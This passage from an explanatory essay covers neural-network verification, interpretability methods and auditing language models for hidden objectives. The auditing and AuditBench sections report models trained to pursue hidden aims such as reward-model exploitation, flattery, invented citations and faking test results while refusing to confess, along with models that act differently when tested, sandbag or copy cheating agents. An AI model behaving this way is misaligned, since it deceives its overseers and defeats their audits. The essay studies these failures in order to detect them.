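Finally, the verifier may have bugs. Even rounding errors in its own calculations can make its answers wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrated this for two earlier tools, and Katz and colleagues admitted that Reluplex could not guarantee its results for this reason. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, while the winner received one and Vibecheck none. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have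 to trust the verifier.

### Nobody can write down "does no harm"

A large enough computer could in principle verify any exact property of a language model's next token, but nobody has turned "does no harm" into an exact property. Whether a paragraph about a poison is harmful depends on facts outside the text, such as who is asking, what they already know and what they do next.

Exact substitutes are easy to write down. One is "The model never prints this sentence", but this still allows the model to print a paraphrase. Another, "A second network never rates the output as harmful", covers paraphrases, but a proof of it would not rule out harmful outputs that the second network mistakenly rates as harmless.

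The sentence filters in the 2026 competition show how hard it is even to describe the inputs. These small networks are meant to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Such a question can be worded in countless ways. The researchers who proposed the problem generated variants of each question, used a language model to turn every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. The verifier had to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box.

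In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, the winner found a point that the filter gets wrong. But some of those points may not correspond to any sentence a person could type, so a counterexample doesn't always reveal a practical fault. A proof also doesn't cover every wording of the same question, because a new wording may fall outside the box.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to build AI systems around proofs. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

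One problem in the 2026 competition contains small versions of all three. A small network steers a simulated drone, and another network, trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion, serves as the world model. The combined network has 275 parameters. The specification is, roughly, that a certain measure of how far the drone is from its target state keeps shrinking, so that the drone settles there. Two verifiers resolved all 80 versions of the problem, proving that the specification holds in 68 and finding counterexamples in the other 12.

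Any world model, even the drone's, is only an approximation, and the proof doesn't cover a gust of wind that the model leaves out. Engineers can make the model deliberately pessimistic, for instance by allowing any wind up to a certain speed and proving the property for all such winds. But if the model allows too much, they can't prove anything, much as interval arithmetic gave 2 where the answer was 1. There is probably a useful middle ground for a drone, but a chatbot's world model would have to cover what millions of people might do after reading its answers, and nobody knows how to put useful bounds on that.

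The difficulty described above applies to the specification too, and the trouble with the ACAS Xu property shows that even experts on a narrow problem can get one wrong. But a specification doesn't have to cover every harm to be useful. It is worth proving that a pump never delivers more than a given dose, even though this leaves out many other harms. A partial specification like this helps most with systems that have one job and a short list of known dangers.

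The verifier's certificates for VGG16 cover slight changes to single pictures. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG16 and are harder to bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and that AI systems at least as critical should meet standards at least as strict. They would require developers to provide the guarantees above some level of risk or capability, and argue that this is plausibly feasible without making the systems uncompetitive. Their argument that developers should bear the burden of proof is persuasive even if the guarantees turn out to be impossible to provide, but the requirement would then amount to a ban. The evidence for feasibility so far comes from small networks with narrow tasks.

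The most promising way around the problem of scale is to certify a model's outputs instead of the model itself. When Claude wrote proofs about 123 software libraries, nobody had to prove anything about Claude's weights, because a proof checker could reject any faulty step. This approach suits any output with an exact standard of correctness, such as a program, a circuit design or a flight plan, but that excludes most of what people ask chatbots for, such as advice about a rash or a divorce.

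## What access to the internals of language models has shown

Researchers can't certify a language model's advice about a rash or a divorce, but they can examine the activations that lead to it, which users don't see, and look for habits the developer hasn't noticed. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each layer outputs 8,192 activations per token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 655 million of them.

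Someone with complete access can record these numbers, change some of them, and run the same prompt again. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods of mechanistic interpretability into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it. Observation alone can mislead, because a network's activations may contain information that has no effect on its output.

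### Probes and steering

This happens even in the distance network, whose output is the sum of its two neurons' activations. On the inputs 3 and 5 the activations are 0 and 2, and on 5 and 3 they are 2 and 0. The output is 2 both times, so the output alone doesn't show which input was larger. Anyone who reads the activations can tell, because the first activation minus the second is positive exactly when the first input is larger.

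That subtraction is a probe, a simple formula that estimates some fact from activations. For a language model, nobody knows the right formula in advance, so researchers fit one to examples. To build a probe for whether a statement is true, they might give the model 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, record the activations h in one layer, and look for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

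$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. (Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products.) Then they test the probe on new statements.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. If we swap the two activations in the distance network, the probe gives the opposite answer, but the output is still 2. A probe for truth may also respond to something that was only correlated with truth in the examples, such as a more formal style.

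Researchers can use steering to test whether a pattern of activations affects behaviour. For example, they might take a model's average activations on honest answers, subtract its average on dishonest ones, and add the difference to the activations while the model writes. If the new answers are more honest, the pattern has some influence on honesty.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write code in a certain style mainly when the prompt contained signs of a test. When they steered it away from the pattern for "this is a test", it wrote as it would for an ordinary user, even with those signs in the prompt. A tester who can only send messages has no equally direct way to do this.

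### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought of looking for. To discover things nobody had in mind, researchers try to split the activations into features, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe as interpretable properties that correspond to directions in the space of activations. Ideally each neuron would stand for one feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. (If Cammarata is right that most neurons are legible after all, the problem is smaller than researchers have assumed.)

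Two numbers are enough to store three features, A, B and C, as long as the features rarely occur together. We can represent each feature by an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart, and add up the arrows of the features that are present. To read off a feature, we multiply the two numbers by the coordinates of its arrow, add the products, and apply ReLU:

| Features present | The two numbers | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
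|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature comes out correctly. Two at once are still recognisable, at half strength, but all three cancel out.

In a real model nobody knows the arrows, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It rewrites the activations h as a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that can't be negative. In the standard version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

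$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error of the rewritten version. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers then guess a name for each feature from the texts in which it is most active, and the name is often too broad.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, March 2025) used features to trace individual computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model would give the same answer whether it worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had memorised a similar sentence.

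The researchers first built a stand-in for the model, in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the ordinary layers. The stand-in doesn't reproduce the model's activations exactly, so for each prompt they added error terms that make up the difference. They copied the attention patterns, which determine where in the text the model takes information from, directly from the original run. Then they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. After they had removed the weak links and grouped similar features, this was the main path:

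1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and these activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, and these activate features that make the name of some capital more likely as the next word.
3. The features from both steps together activate features for answering "Austin".

There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

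The path was still only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it on that model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features' activity with that of the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. This is hard to explain unless the model uses a step that represents the state.

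Tracing can also reveal that a model's account of its work is wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people, but had to find its own way of doing the calculation.

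### What the traces miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they cover only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. Understanding one trace took a few hours of human work, for prompts of only tens of words. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia.

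Part of the remainder is the error terms, which nobody can interpret. In the largest stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was about 22%, even with an average of 235 features active per token. On unusual text, error terms can make up almost the whole trace. Researchers traced the model's refusal of a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for malicious software. Almost everything on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't find out what had led to the refusal. This gap is serious because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write this way.

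The method also takes the attention patterns as given. When the model is asked which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it correctly answers "B". The trace attributes this answer to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)". It doesn't explain the step of most interest, which is how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

And a trace that passes its tests may not be the only one that would, as Méloux and colleagues found for much smaller networks.

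### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Anthropic tested whether access helps investigators who don't already know the answer. The researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to admit that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

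Three teams with access to the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests designed to expose it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

This supports the case for access, but it is a comparison with only one team. It also doesn't separate the value of having the weights from the value of having the training data, which Casper and colleagues count as "outside-the-box" access. A team might find documents about reward-model biases by searching the training data, without examining the model's activations.

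Lindsey and colleagues traced the same kind of model and were surprised to find that features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the model. Training had apparently tied the objective to the model's role as an assistant. They suggest auditing other models by examining the features that are always active in that role, though in this case they already knew the objective.

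### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that allows much larger comparisons. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some versions on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, either by penalising confessions (the stronger method) or only by providing examples of answers without confessions (the weaker one). This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

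The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

The three best tools were all black-box. One gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual conversation format. Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The third, called prefilling, sets the first words of the model's answer. The three tools helped only when another language model supplied a wide variety of prompts.

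| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without varied prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. They hardly made a difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training (34.4% against 33.5%). On models given the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

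One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. An agent chatting with the model discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. However, it succeeded in 15 with either of two black-box tools, which don't use the model's internals.

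Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped to find this. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model was trained.

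These results show which tool is the best use of limited effort. They don't show that access to the internals is nearly useless, because an investigator with complete access can use every black-box tool as well. But an extra tool can do harm. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false admissions.

The agent's limitations also made the white-box tools less useful. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was the right clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. However, the white-box tools may have had an easier task here than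 they would on a real model, because training a model for one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces in its activations than a fault that develops by itself.

The black-box tools in the benchmark also let auditors do things that ordinary chatbot users can't, such as removing the conversation format or dictating the first words of an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

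### Should researchers look for mechanisms at all?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that researchers must learn to understand AI models before they become overwhelmingly powerful. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him as saying that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His best argument is that a model that deceives people may also behave well whenever they test it, so developers need evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

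AuditBench makes that date look optimistic. It also weakens the argument somewhat, since its models were trained to conceal their behaviour and unusual prompts were still the best way to expose them. But these models were not planning to deceive anyone. Amodei is mainly concerned with models that could recognise unusual prompts as tests, and those might be much harder to expose this way.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a terabyte-sized model can't be reduced to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, just as nobody explains the weather molecule by molecule. They also argued that years of research had produced little of practical use. Drawing on Wolfram, Ball similarly suggests in *On AI "Black Boxes"* that measuring a network perfectly need not bring understanding.

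This argument is convincing against explaining a whole model, which Lillicrap and Kording doubted for similar reasons, but less convincing against partial explanations. The Dallas trace is short enough to understand, and the experiment with California confirmed its central step, even though most of what the model did on that prompt is still unexplained. Hendrycks and Hiscott would still study internals, but they prefer to start from patterns across many neurons, such as a direction for honesty, and work down from there. This approach requires the same access as circuit tracing, and its record is also mixed. On AuditBench, steering towards honesty did worst of all, while steering with a pattern taken from confessions was one of the two best white-box tools.

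In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up near-complete reverse engineering as their main aim. They now pick problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on test tasks with a clear result, because researchers can easily fool themselves with explanations that merely look good. Test tasks expose this quickly. In AuditBench, for example, tools that had produced accurate clues on their own failed to help the agent.

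The difficulty with this approach is choosing the tasks. White-box tools helped with the easiest quarter of the AuditBench models but not with most of the others, so someone who had tested them only on that quarter would have wrongly concluded that they help in general. A complete understanding of a model wouldn't depend on such choices, which is one reason ARC and others still pursue it. But nobody has achieved it even for a network with 432 parameters, so the pragmatic approach seems the better choice for developers who are releasing models now.

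*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), is organised around whether understanding models makes them safer. They treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six. The other four are studying how models develop during training, tracing behaviour back to its causes over time, having models interpret themselves, and automating the research. They argue that behavioural tests are not robust against failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. They also say it isn't clear that present mechanistic methods can deal with the failures these tests miss, and they warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

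Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to combine evidence from inside and outside the model. Combining the two is sensible, but it adds little security if both kinds of method fail on the same models. On the AuditBench models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### The same weights among other agents

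A model's weights determine how it responds to a text, but not which texts it receives. The AuditBench model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had the same weights in every conversation, but whether it was biased depended on what the user had said about themselves. When models work in teams, much of the text they receive comes from other models.

Suppose an agent rarely cheats when alone, but starts to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If other agents see its work and react in the same way, cheating could spread through the whole team.

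An evaluator who tested such agents one at a time would correctly find that they rarely cheat when alone, but this would be a poor guide to how they behave in a team. With complete access, the evaluator could rerun any agent with a teammate's messages added to its prompt and trace which activations change, but they would have to think of trying this. A tendency to copy others may be visible in the activations of an agent that works alone. To find it, the evaluator would need to know what to look for, or have a method that finds such tendencies without being told what they are.

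Predicting how a whole network of agents will behave requires knowing, besides the weights, which agents exchange messages, what tasks they have, and which agent cheats first.

### How much a clean audit is worth

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe misalignment that is present throughout a model's behaviour but unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The argument is based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way the company trained the models in question, and tests of the finished models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its overall rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

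Evidence from internals could in principle support such a claim, but only if the methods would probably have found a problem. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden fault, and that an audit finds an existing fault with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has a fault anyway is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}.$$

Audits of the hardest AuditBench models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average. At that detection rate (d = 0.222), a clean audit lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to 8%. With the best tool on the easiest models, d is 0.866 and the probability falls to 1.5%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for a new model from a leading company. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their own tracing method found no problem, that would be only a "very modest" reason to think a model safe,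 because there was a significant chance that they had missed one.

Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Anthropic lists a further limitation in its report, which is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

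METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

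METR considered the models' limited abilities the most important support for the claim, but those limits will disappear as the models improve. Knowledge of the models' internals did not provide comparable assurance.

METR's access was also narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of the report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of the evidence and could not examine the models' activations. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic has since announced terms that give independent evaluators more access to information, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews.
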